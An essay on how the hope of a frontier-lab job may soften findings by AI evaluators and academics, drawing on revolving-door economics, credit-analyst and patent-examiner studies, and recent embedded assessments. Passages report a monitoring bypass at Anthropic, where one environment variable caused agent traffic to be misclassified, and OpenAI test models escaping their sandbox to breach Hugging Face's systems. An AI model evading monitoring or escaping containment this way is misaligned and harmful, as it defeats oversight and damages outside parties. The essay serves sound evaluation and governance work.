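# Future lab jobs as a conflict of interest for AI evaluators and academics

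## The conflict of interest and the people who may have it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what the public knows about the risks of these models comes from the labs themselves, and some comes from outside evaluators, the people and organisations that assess a lab's models or practices without working for the lab. Outside evaluation takes much the same skills as safety research inside a lab, and few employers pay for those skills. So someone who assesses a lab today may hope to work there in a few years, or may know that the lab would probably hire them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described evaluators as facing a lopsided balance of power and potential conflicts of interest, with no uniform rules.

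### Conflict of interest, revolving door, capture

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as a hoped-for job, could improperly influence a professional judgment, whether or not it does. The interest is secondary to a duty, which for an evaluator is to report accurately what a model can do and how well the lab controls it. Suppose a doctor on the committee that picks a hospital's drugs owns shares in one of the manufacturers. She has a conflict as soon as that manufacturer's drug comes up for discussion, even if she votes against it or votes for it because it is the best one.

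Saying that an evaluator has a conflict of interest describes her position and implies nothing about her conduct. The harm to guard against is a softened finding, one more favourable to a lab than an evaluator with no stake would have reached from the same evidence.

The revolving door is the movement of people between the bodies that oversee an industry and the firms in it. Examples include a bank examiner who takes a job at a bank she used to inspect and a bank's compliance officer who joins the regulator. Regulatory capture is the state in which an overseer serves the interests of the industry it oversees instead of the public's. For example, a captured taxi commission might keep refusing every new licence because the existing owners want it to. Capture can occur without anyone changing jobs, for instance when the overseer depends on the industry for all its information, and even frequent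 job changes don't always lead to it. Capture describes an institution, and establishing it takes much more evidence than establishing a conflict of interest, which a single person can have for a short time.

### The evaluators and those who rely on them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, probably has the longest public record of this work of any evaluation organisation. Its staff test new models before release, review the reports in which labs argue that their risks are under control, and investigate incidents. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, 19 of which METR marks as partnerships with the company concerned. The three done without company involvement all covered models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download. Going by this list, METR has never assessed a closed model without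 the developer's cooperation.

METR has published unwelcome results despite its cooperation with AI companies. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and development and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models that, in METR's view, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

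METR is funded by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. It refuses donations from employees of frontier labs and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. It has worked with OpenAI to test the company's countermeasures against scheming.

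Some evaluators work for governments. The UK AI Security Institute has built up a testing team since November 2023. It tests whether AI models can help with chemical and biological weapons, hack or act autonomously, and how strong their safeguards are, in some cases before release. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute took its present name in February 2025, put checking companies' claims first among the benefits of outside testing and said such testing will often have "legitimacy through their independence and absence of conflicts of interest". The institute also thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. Testers therefore have to use a lot of judgment, for example in deciding how much effort to put into drawing out a model's full abilities before reporting what it can do.

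The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, a company announcement from before the renaming, said that the institute would use evaluation data to inform standards and policies. Scale AI had a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. METR has a contract to advise the office on assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, and the UK institute is among METR's donors. Judgments made at evaluation organisations can therefore reach regulators.

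Academics are the third group. They write the benchmarks and test methods that the other evaluators use, publish criticism of those methods, and advise legislators and journalists. For example, NPR asked Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who works on AI evaluation, how far the tests can be trusted, and she said researchers had yet to work out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Academics seldom evaluate a named company under contract, but a paper on whether a safeguard works or a benchmark is valid can still help or hurt a lab, and its author may be applying for jobs that same year.

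The labs also use this work. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers can use evaluations to test, fix and retest a model before deciding whether to release it. Legislators have started to use it too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and that the Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to retain a third party for a yearly audit. When rules require an independent evaluator, someone has to decide who qualifies.

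### How a hoped-for job differs from other interests

Most interests that threaten independence leave a record that people can check. A past job appears on a CV, with dates. Shares appear on a statement, and their owner can sell them. Payment from the assessed company appears in a contract and in the accounts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would assess Anthropic, and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that people who assess a lab from within should have no other significant business with it. Readers can take either side on the Accenture arrangement because they know about it. Friendship is harder to check because nobody records it, but the friend knows about it, colleagues tend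 to know too, and an evaluator can answer directly when asked.

An evaluator or academic may hope for a job at an AI lab without telling anyone. The first record appears when she writes to a recruiter or has an interview. Outsiders usually learn nothing until she moves to the lab, which may be a year after she made her assessment.

The conflict can also affect someone who never joins a lab. Suppose two evaluators work on the same assessment and both hope to join the lab, which later hires only one of them. Their interests were identical during the assessment, but a list of people who went to work for labs would include only the one who was hired. The list would also include a third colleague who gave the lab no thought at the time and accepted an unexpected offer two years later. A move to a lab is therefore poor evidence that a conflict existed during the assessment, and no evidence that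 a finding was too lenient.

A researcher also can't sell off the prospect of a lab job as a shareholder can sell stock, because a good researcher stays employable. She can only promise not to apply for or not to accept such a job for a time, and she gives up something by promising this even if she had no plans to leave.

Tests of independence tend not to cover the prospect of a future lab job. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic asks that its evaluators hold no stake in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who hoped to join Anthropic soon could meet all of these conditions.

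An offer to buy an evaluation company raises the same problem for its whole staff at once. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes a report by the news outlet The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. If the report is right, the refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but Goodfire also had a very large prospective interest for a while, and the public learned about it from the press.

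### Embedded assessments

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to query a model. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a lab's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments because, they say, many risks now depend on how a lab uses and supervises its own models internally, which can't be seen through an API. They compare embedded assessments to on-site inspections in banking, nuclear power and food production.

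METR carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that the company uses to monitor its internal AI agents. One of the weaknesses was in how the system attributed activity to its source. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start) could cause internal agents' traffic to be misclassified, and monitoring would then probably miss it.

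The second followed an accident in July 2026, when models under test inside OpenAI escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, sent three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the agents had behaved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI had at first given them two days and then invited them back twice. The researchers could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave a good part of the analysis to AI agents, which they rated as much less reliable than human researchers.

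On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Both companies have since signed agreements on rather different terms.

Anthropic's access arrangement came first. Reuters reported on 15 October, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs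 Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements in some detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI and said that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

| Assessor and lab | People and time | Subject | Terms | Source |
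|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, in place by 15 October | Risk levels, incidents, company practices | No veto for Anthropic; narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Reuters |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Whether models subvert their training or controls | Two public reports; no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable; remarks by staff need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | thezvi |
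| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce has editorial control but may not publish results on internal-only models | Transluce |
| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; narrower scope than METR had proposed | thezvi |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | Model internals during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings | thezvi |

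Critics said OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. On the published terms, the critics seem right that OpenAI fell short, though the pilot could still grow into what Altman described.

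Hoping for a job at the lab is a more serious conflict of interest for an embedded evaluator, mainly because a softened finding is harder to catch. If an evaluator reads the results of an API test too kindly, another team with the same access can rerun the test. An embedded team works from logs, code and conversations that no other outsider may see, and the lab can redact part of the team's report. METR called the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. If the tester had played it down, probably no one outside Anthropic would have noticed.

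Evaluators may also work closely with a lab's staff. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. This helps the assessment, but months of working together in the same offices also resemble a trial period, in which each side learns whether it would like to work with the other. The labs also have a say in who comes. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends, and OpenAI may screen them for conflicts of interest. But OpenAI is also the prospective employer, so it may not see an evaluator's wish to work there as much of a problem.

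These are reasons to add safeguards, but hardly reasons to go back to testing from outside, given what one person found in three weeks in the Anthropic pilot. But the pilots do not settle how embedded evaluators would handle the findings a lab would least welcome. A lab can patch a hole in its monitoring and be glad to know of it, but it has less reason to welcome the conclusion that it broke its own safety commitments. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments at OpenAI is set up to check for that.

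OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an embedded evaluator may join a competitor of the lab she assessed, to protect that lab's trade secrets. A rule written only for that purpose would leave her free to join the lab itself, because doing so would not reveal its secrets to a competitor.

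## How the prospect of a job could change a finding

Economists have two main hypotheses about how an overseer behaves when she may later work for a firm she oversees. Under the capture hypothesis, she goes easy on the firm so that it will hire her. Under the skill-signalling hypothesis, she works more rigorously, because the firm wants able people and her current work is the best evidence of her ability. Elisabeth Kempf compares the two in *The Job Rating Game* (2019), a study of credit analysts who left rating agencies for investment banks, and notes that theory alone can't show which effect is stronger.

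### Routes to a softer finding

The crudest route is a bargain in which the evaluator leaves out a result and the lab gives her a job. Darleen Druyun, the US Air Force's top career procurement officer until 2002, is a standard example from defence. *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) says she approved a Boeing contract at inflated prices in return for better job prospects there. The court records suggest that the higher price was more a favour to a company she expected to join than her side of a bargain. According to Jablonski, in *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*, Druyun negotiated a job with Boeing while still in office. She agreed to a higher price for 100 tanker aircraft than she thought appropriate, partly as a "parting gift" and partly to ingratiate herself with her future employer. Boeing had hired her daughter and future son-in-law at her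 request in 2000, according to the US Department of Justice, which reached a $565 million settlement with the company over this and other matters.

Explicit deals to trade a favorable finding for a job are probably rare among AI evaluators. Both sides would have to trust each other with a secret that could ruin them, and neither could sue if the other broke the deal.

An evaluator can also build up goodwill with a lab without any agreement. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2021) explains how this could work even if nobody discusses it. Hires are public, so officials can see who got a good job after which kind of report, whereas they can't know whether the firm bribed the last official, because bribes are secret.

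In their model, a firm that expects to stay in business indefinitely deals with a succession of experts, each of whom writes one report and then looks for a job. An expert who finds evidence that a product is unsafe can sometimes hide it, at a personal cost, but can't invent evidence. If the firm rewards clean reports with well-paid jobs, experts hide what they can. If it once fails to pay, later experts notice and report everything from then on. The largest premium over ordinary pay that an expert can believe in is

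δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη)

where q is the probability that the product is unsafe, η the probability that the expert can't hide the evidence, G the firm's profit from approval, and δ (between 0 and 1) the weight the firm gives to the next period relative to this one. Capture becomes possible once this premium exceeds the expert's cost of hiding evidence. With the values that De Chiara and Schwarz use in their illustrations (q = 0.5, η = 0.8, G = 20 and a hiding cost of 0.5), that happens when δ passes about 0.23, so even a rather impatient firm could keep the arrangement going. If the firm deals with the agency only once, however, it has no reason to pay after it has the report, and nobody would believe the promise.

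Frontier labs fit these conditions fairly well. There are few of them, the same evaluators keep returning to them, and it's usually easy to see who joins. The model assumes that the firm wants to use jobs to encourage leniency, and a lab may not. But the prospect of a job could still influence evaluators who believe that leniency improves their chances. If the first few people a lab hired from evaluation organisations happened to have written mild reports, their former colleagues could infer that the lab favours lenient evaluators, even if it has no such policy.

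Brezis and Weiss (1997) treat a later job that pays more than a regulator could otherwise earn as an implicit bribe, which a firm has reason to offer when it would profit more from lax regulation than the job would cost. A lab pays good researchers high salaries anyway, so favouring a lenient one might cost it almost nothing. Brezis (2017), in *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door*, adds that a captured regulator is lenient towards one firm and strict with the others. An evaluator who hoped to join a particular lab could likewise be hard on its competitors, so a general reputation for toughness doesn't rule out leniency towards that lab.

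Motivated reasoning is the tendency to hold evidence for an unwelcome conclusion to a higher standard than evidence for a welcome one, and it requires no intention. Suppose an evaluator sees a run in which the model seems to have sabotaged its task. She looks for a bug in the test environment, finds one and discards the run, which is good practice. When the model behaves well, she doesn't look for bugs. An auditor would find no fault with any single step, but the overall result would still be too favourable. Asking her whether she had softened anything wouldn't reveal the bias, because she would sincerely say no.

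*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a related pressure on officials who want to serve the public but dislike criticism. They make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes hidden from the public, even if they aren't deceiving themselves and don't want a job in the industry. AI evaluators probably face a similar pressure. If an evaluator wrongly reports a flaw, the lab will tell her within days, but a flaw she wrongly dismissed may not come to light for years. The hope of a job would add to this pressure.

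Some evaluators think well of a lab before they test its models. Someone who believes that a lab is handling the risks responsibly will tend to interpret an unclear result favorably, and will also find it easier to take a job there. In that case, the same opinion explains both the mild report and the move, and the prospect of the job did not affect the finding.

The prospect of a lab job can still matter earlier, by affecting who becomes an evaluator. If evaluation work looks like a good way into a lab, it will attract people who would like to work in one. It may also attract more capable people, which Brezis counts among the benefits of the revolving door. But people who distrust the labs may choose outside evaluation because they don't want to work for one.

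### How the same prospect could sharpen a finding

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, formally modelled the skill-signalling hypothesis. A regulator monitors a firm that may later employ her. She can work to improve her qualifications for the industry, and she and the firm may also strike a side deal over what she finds. They deal only once, so nobody's reputation with later regulators is at stake.

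The government can gain from this set-up in several ways. The effort that makes the regulator attractive to the firm can also make her better at her present job. She may regulate more aggressively to show the firm how well qualified she is. Even the chance of a corrupt deal can help, because she has to find something before the firm will pay her to hide it. She therefore monitors harder, and some of the deals fall through.

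The result about corrupt deals probably doesn't apply well to AI. A government that knew about the collusion could discount a clean report, but legislators and customers who read an evaluation of a model usually can't. A clean report may reassure them more than no report would. The signalling result applies better, as long as the lab can recognise good work and wants to hire the people who do it.

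*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) is about investment by regulated utilities. A power company can't undo building a plant, so a regulator could afterwards set prices too low to cover its cost, and a company that foresees this won't build. In Salant's model, managers and regulators play a repeated game and can base their actions on what happened before. If they all serve limited terms that end together, incentives to invest are minimal, since nobody will be around to reward or punish what the others do near the end. With staggered terms and a revolving door, cooperation can hold and the firms can perform better.

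Salant's concern is a regulator who treats the firm too harshly, whereas the worry about AI evaluators is that they may be too lenient. Access may be the nearest counterpart in AI to a utility's investment. A lab might open its systems more readily to people it expects to treat it fairly, and better access makes for better assessments. But Salant measures success by how well the regulated firms perform, so we can't infer that an evaluator would publish a result that put the lab's cooperation at risk.

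More movement between jobs may also start to do harm beyond some point. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2011), in *Credit Ratings Accuracy and Analyst Incentives*, model rating analysts who can stay at their agency or move to a bank. Accuracy increases with the agency's monitoring of its analysts and with the banks' profitability, which they call a positive revolving door effect. But accuracy need not rise or fall steadily with an analyst's probability of leaving. The agency pays for good work through incentive contracts and gets no benefit from analysts who move. So if a few departures to labs did an evaluation organisation no harm, many departures still might.

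A tough finding can also be inaccurate. In Brezis's model, officials create more regulation than the economy needs because they understand the rules better than anyone and firms will later pay for that knowledge. An AI evaluator could similarly recommend a test so elaborate that labs would want to hire her to run it. The hope of a job would have distorted her advice, though nobody would accuse her of leniency.

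Both hypotheses can be true of one person. An evaluator might search very hard for flaws to show her skill, then describe them gently to show that she would be easy to work with. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive had influenced her, and a later job at a lab wouldn't settle the question. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, for instance, reports that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on days when the firms announced that they had hired a former regulator. Investors may have expected favours from the agency or valued the former regulator's expertise.

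### When softening a finding would pay

Much depends, then, on what an evaluator thinks a lab rewards. If she weighed the matter purely as a calculation, softening a finding would pay when

h × V > e × L + c

Here h is how much softening the finding raises her chance of getting the job, and V is how much more the job is worth to her than her next best option. The probability that someone exposes her is e, L is what she would lose if exposed, and c is the personal cost of being dishonest, expressed in money. De Chiara and Schwarz use a similar condition. Without a bonus for honest reporting, their expert hides evidence if the pay after a clean report, minus the cost of hiding, is at least the pay after a damaging one. But their expert is sure of the job and runs no risk of exposure.

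Suppose, using invented numbers, that softening a finding raises a researcher's chance of a lab job by 2 percentage points, and that the job would be worth $1.5 million more to her in total than the alternative. Her expected gain is 0.02 × $1.5 million, or $30,000. If the risk of exposure is 5% and exposure would cost her $1 million, her expected loss is $50,000, so softening the finding would leave her worse off even if she had no scruples. At a 1% risk, the expected loss falls to $10,000 and she comes out $20,000 ahead, which makes softening worthwhile unless she values being honest at more than that. If she had no scruples, she would break even at a 3% risk.

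Suppose instead that the lab rewards rigour, so that softening the finding lowers her chance of getting the job by 2 percentage points. She loses $30,000 in expected job value on top of the expected cost of exposure. Her total expected loss is $40,000 if the risk of exposure is 1% and $80,000 if it is 5%, before counting any personal cost. A more valuable job would increase the loss. High salaries at labs therefore don't show by themselves that evaluators have a reason to be lenient, because they strengthen whichever incentive the lab's hiring creates.

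The result is quite sensitive to h. If the risk of exposure is 1% and c is zero, a rise of two-thirds of a percentage point is enough to break even, and hardly anyone could estimate their chances that precisely. Few evaluators would do this calculation, and those who soften findings probably do so without it.

The inequality still helps show what the different routes change. With motivated reasoning, c is close to zero because the evaluator doesn't feel dishonest, and e is small because she has written nothing she knows to be false. Repeated softening raises e. If she needed ten softened findings to gain the 2 points, each with an independent 1% risk of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure would be nearly 10%. With the same $1 million loss, her expected loss would be about $96,000, far more than the $30,000 she stood to gain.

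### Points of discretion in an AI evaluation

The risk of exposure also varies within a single evaluation. An evaluator who wanted to soften a finding would seldom have to falsify anything, because the work involves many judgment calls.

| Choice | How it could soften a finding | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | She agrees to leave out the system most likely to fail | The agreed scope is on paper; a wider scope that she never proposed is not |
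| Effort spent drawing out abilities | She stops after a few prompts or tools | Logs of what she tried, but nothing on what she could have tried |
| Thresholds | She sets the level that counts as dangerous too high, or moves it after seeing results | Strong if she dated and filed it beforehand, otherwise weak |
| Ambiguous runs | She discards them or counts them as harmless | Strong if she keeps the transcripts, since others can score them again |
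| Wording | She writes "no evidence of" where "could not rule out" would be fairer | The final text, and drafts if anyone keeps them |
| Redactions | She accepts the removal of a damaging passage without protest | Letters between her and the lab; readers see it only if the report marks the gap |
| Timing | She accepts too short a deadline, or publishes after the model's release | Dates are easy to check, the reasons for them less so |
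| Follow-up | She doesn't check whether the lab fixed the flaw | Usually none |

Effort matters a great deal because a model's measured ability depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. Both figures are accurate, and an evaluator could put either in her summary. She could also stop testing before discovering that better tools would have doubled the 5%. Readers of her report would see that she had tested the model, but they couldn't tell what she would have found with another week of work.

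How an evaluator counts ambiguous runs can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a lab must add safeguards if the success rate reaches 12%, and 200 runs produce 18 clear successes, 172 clear failures and 10 runs that nobody can classify with confidence. Counting the unclear runs as successes gives 14%, and leaving them out gives 9.5%. Others can at least check this choice, because a colleague who hasn't seen the first evaluator's verdicts can score the ten transcripts afresh.

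Evaluators don't always make these choices alone. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026), labs largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. The choice left to an evaluator is therefore often how strongly to object. For example, developers have reportedly imposed very short deadlines, which make it hard to reach confident conclusions. An evaluator who accepts such a deadline can describe how it limited her work or leave that out.

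An evaluator can also soften a finding by wording it too broadly. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to limit each finding to the version, uses and conditions they examined, and to list what they excluded. A claim such as "the model cannot carry out this attack" becomes much weaker once the reader learns that the evaluator tested an early version for four days without internet access.

A good record can reveal some omissions, but not the questions an evaluator decided not to ask. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators get any further information they request unless the lab has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. They also recommend that evaluators state whether redactions are material to the conclusions, and publish reports at least quarterly that include recommendations the lab has not yet addressed. A reader could then notice that a flaw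 had gone unfixed for six months.

Even a complete record of an evaluator's choices does not show the motives behind them. Evaluators run out of time and money, some redactions protect real secrets, and a narrow scope may be the only one available. But an evaluator with a conflict of interest would find it safest to ask for a little less, test a little less and not go back to check.

### Do labs want tough evaluators?

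A lab that takes safety seriously might hire the toughest evaluators it can find, because it needs people who can find flaws in its own models. A flaw that everyone missed can be very damaging, as OpenAI learned when its models broke into Hugging Face. If labs hire this way, h is negative and the conflict of interest mostly goes away.

Anthropic gave METR employee-level access a few months after METR's blunt public review found part of an Anthropic risk report inadequate, so the review evidently didn't end their relationship. But giving an organisation access is different from offering one of its staff a job, and Anthropic also gained credibility from working with an evaluator known to be independent.

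Studies of credit ratings suggest that an employer can value accuracy and still dislike bad news. Kempf (2017), in a draft of *The Job Rating Game*, found that investment banks mostly rewarded accuracy, but that optimism improved analysts' chances at banks whose securities they had recently rated. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter, in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, found that Moody's tended to promote accurate analysts but was less likely to promote those who downgraded often. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. The comparison with AI labs is loose, because a rating agency has to please customers in a way that a lab's research team does not. Kempf's result about optimism is more worrying for AI, because an evaluator who hopes to join a lab she has just assessed is in much the same position as those analysts.

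The claim also doesn't distinguish between kinds of toughness. It is plausible for evaluators who find technical flaws that a lab can fix, but rather doubtful for those who publicly conclude that a lab broke its own commitments. Researchers at the lab might enjoy working with an evaluator who reached that conclusion, but they may not have the final say on hiring her.

Even a lab that sincerely wants tough evaluators has to convince them of it, because h in the inequality is the evaluator's own estimate. A line in a job advertisement is unlikely to convince them. The mechanism that De Chiara and Schwarz describe could work in the public's favour, since everyone can see whom a lab hires. If a lab hired someone soon after she published an accurate and damaging report about it, other evaluators would have reason to think that such reports don't keep people from getting jobs. They might also suspect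 that the lab was buying off a critic, which would be hard to rule out from outside.

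## Cases where judgments were softer towards a future employer

To find out whether the prospect of a job softened a judgment, researchers have to estimate what the judgment would have been without it. Economists have done this by comparing one agency's credit ratings with another's, one analyst's stock forecasts with her peers' forecasts, and an official's decisions about her later employer with her decisions about everyone else. With each kind of comparison, they have found softer judgments towards future employers in at least one profession. Other studies, for example of bank supervisors and government lawyers, have found no such effect or tougher scrutiny.

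### Analysts who joined companies they had covered

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Analysts at rating agencies often leave for firms they have rated, and many people assume that the prospect of such a job makes them lenient. *The Job Rating Game* quotes Barney Frank, a former US congressman, as saying that criticising a firm while hoping for a job there "goes against what we know about human nature".

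*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) tested whether credit analysts favour companies that later hire them, using other agencies' ratings as a benchmark. Its difference-in-differences design measures how the gap between agencies' ratings changes over time and ignores how large it was to begin with. Suppose an analyst's agency has always rated a company one notch (the smallest step on the scale) below a second agency, then raises its rating to match shortly before the company hires her. The original gap means little, because agencies use different methods. The change is more suspicious, because good news about the company should have led the second agency to raise its rating too.

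Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved. They found no evidence that the same analysts inflated their ratings of other firms, so the analysts weren't simply generous. The inflated ratings also became less informative when compared with market-based measures of the hiring firms' credit quality, so the analysts probably hadn't noticed real strengths that other agencies missed.

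The effect was modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings according to Tabakovic and Wollmann, whose own study of patent examiners comes below. If the standard deviation were four notches, for example, ratings would be inflated by 0.4 of a notch on average, equivalent to raising two in five by a full notch.

The study's main weakness is that its data don't show why an analyst became more generous. She may have wanted the job, or a good opinion of the company may explain both the rating and the move. The market data suggest that such an opinion was wrong, but she could still have held it sincerely. The timing fits the job explanation, and similar timing has been found elsewhere. According to ProMarket, Kempf found that analysts who later left Moody's rated their future employers no differently on average, but that their performance on those employers' securities got worse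 in their last year.

Stock analysts at brokerages are in a similar position, because they publish earnings forecasts, price targets and buy or sell recommendations for companies that often hire the analysts who cover them. Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, compared analysts who made this move with other analysts to test whether their reports became biased in the year before they left. An earlier draft used a sample of 299 analysts from 1999 to 2004, according to International Business Times.

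In their final year, the analysts who moved were more optimistic than their peers about the companies that hired them and more pessimistic about other companies. This pessimism fits Brezis's argument that a captured regulator is strict with the other firms. It differs from the result of the credit study, where ratings of other firms were not inflated.

Lourie considered other explanations. Udland reported in *There's A Disturbing Pattern Of Wall Street Analysts Recommending Companies* that, according to the draft, the analysts who moved made less accurate earnings forecasts than others on average, so companies were not just picking the best forecasters. Analysts who spent at least a year in another job before joining a company they had once covered showed no change in their last year as analysts. If companies tended to hire people with some permanent trait, such as optimism about business,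 it should have shown up in this group too.

Lourie still says innocent explanations "cannot be completely ruled out", and at least one seems fairly strong. An analyst who likes company A and dislikes company B is more likely to end up at A, which produces the same pattern even if she never tried to please anyone. The analysts who worked elsewhere first don't settle this, because a company that recruits people for their recent praise will mostly find them among analysts who are still publishing.

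The rules required analysts to disclose an actual, material conflict of interest, and the regulator took this to include pursuing a job with a company they covered. Lourie's draft, *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2014), examined hundreds of reports by analysts who later moved and found no such disclosure in any of them. Some of these analysts may not have started job talks when they wrote, but it's hard to believe that none had. International Business Times found one documented penalty, for an analyst who had written three reports on a company while she was pursuing and then accepting a job there. The regulator fined her $12,500 in 2007, and after she appealed, the penalty became a $20,000 fine and a two-year suspension.

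### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

Patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Many leave after a few years to join the law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' service earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly qualified patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. The cover sheet of their correspondence lists both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

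Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, asked whether patent examiners are more lenient towards firms that later hire them. The figures here come from the July 2024 revision, which is still a working paper. They cover just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015. The patent office granted 63% of the applications. Examiners who later left to practise patent law handled 7% of all applications.

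In their strictest comparison, Tabakovic and Wollmann control for how generous each examiner usually is and how well each firm's applications usually do. This addresses the objections that examiners who leave are soft on everyone and that firms that hire examiners file better applications. Examiners also can't pick easy cases from a favoured firm, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit.

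Patent examiners granted applications at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firm that later hired them. That is an increase from about 67 grants per hundred applications to between 76 and 79, or 12.6% to 17.6% more patents. The 8.5-point estimate, from the strictest version of the analysis, has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 points.

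The result still has the same basic problem as the analyst studies, which Tabakovic and Wollmann set out in a simple equation:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is how much protection the examiner grants a firm, and x is how much she would like to work there. η is the protection she thinks the firm deserves for reasons that may also make her want to work there, and ε is the protection it deserves for unrelated reasons. If θ is above zero, wanting the job makes her more lenient. But the data record only who was hired, so they don't show how much each examiner wanted the job. If an examiner granted a firm's applications because she thought they were excellent, and applied to work there for the same reason, her grant rate for that firm would be high even if θ were zero.

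Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore ran several more tests, each of which makes some innocent explanation less likely.

| Test | Result | Explanation it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the later employer's ZIP code that did not hire the examiner | Grant rate 4.2 to 7.5 points higher | She had a liking for one particular firm |
| Years of strong and weak private-sector job growth | Later employers' advantage averaged 16 points in strong years and 7.4 in weak ones | She had a fixed preference, which wouldn't depend on the economy |
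| Firms near the examiner's old university | Examiners who left granted more patents to nearer firms; those who stayed did not | She learned from good applications where to apply, or favoured her home region out of loyalty |
| Later citations of the patents she granted | 21% to 27% fewer for patents granted to the later employer | The later employer's applications were better |

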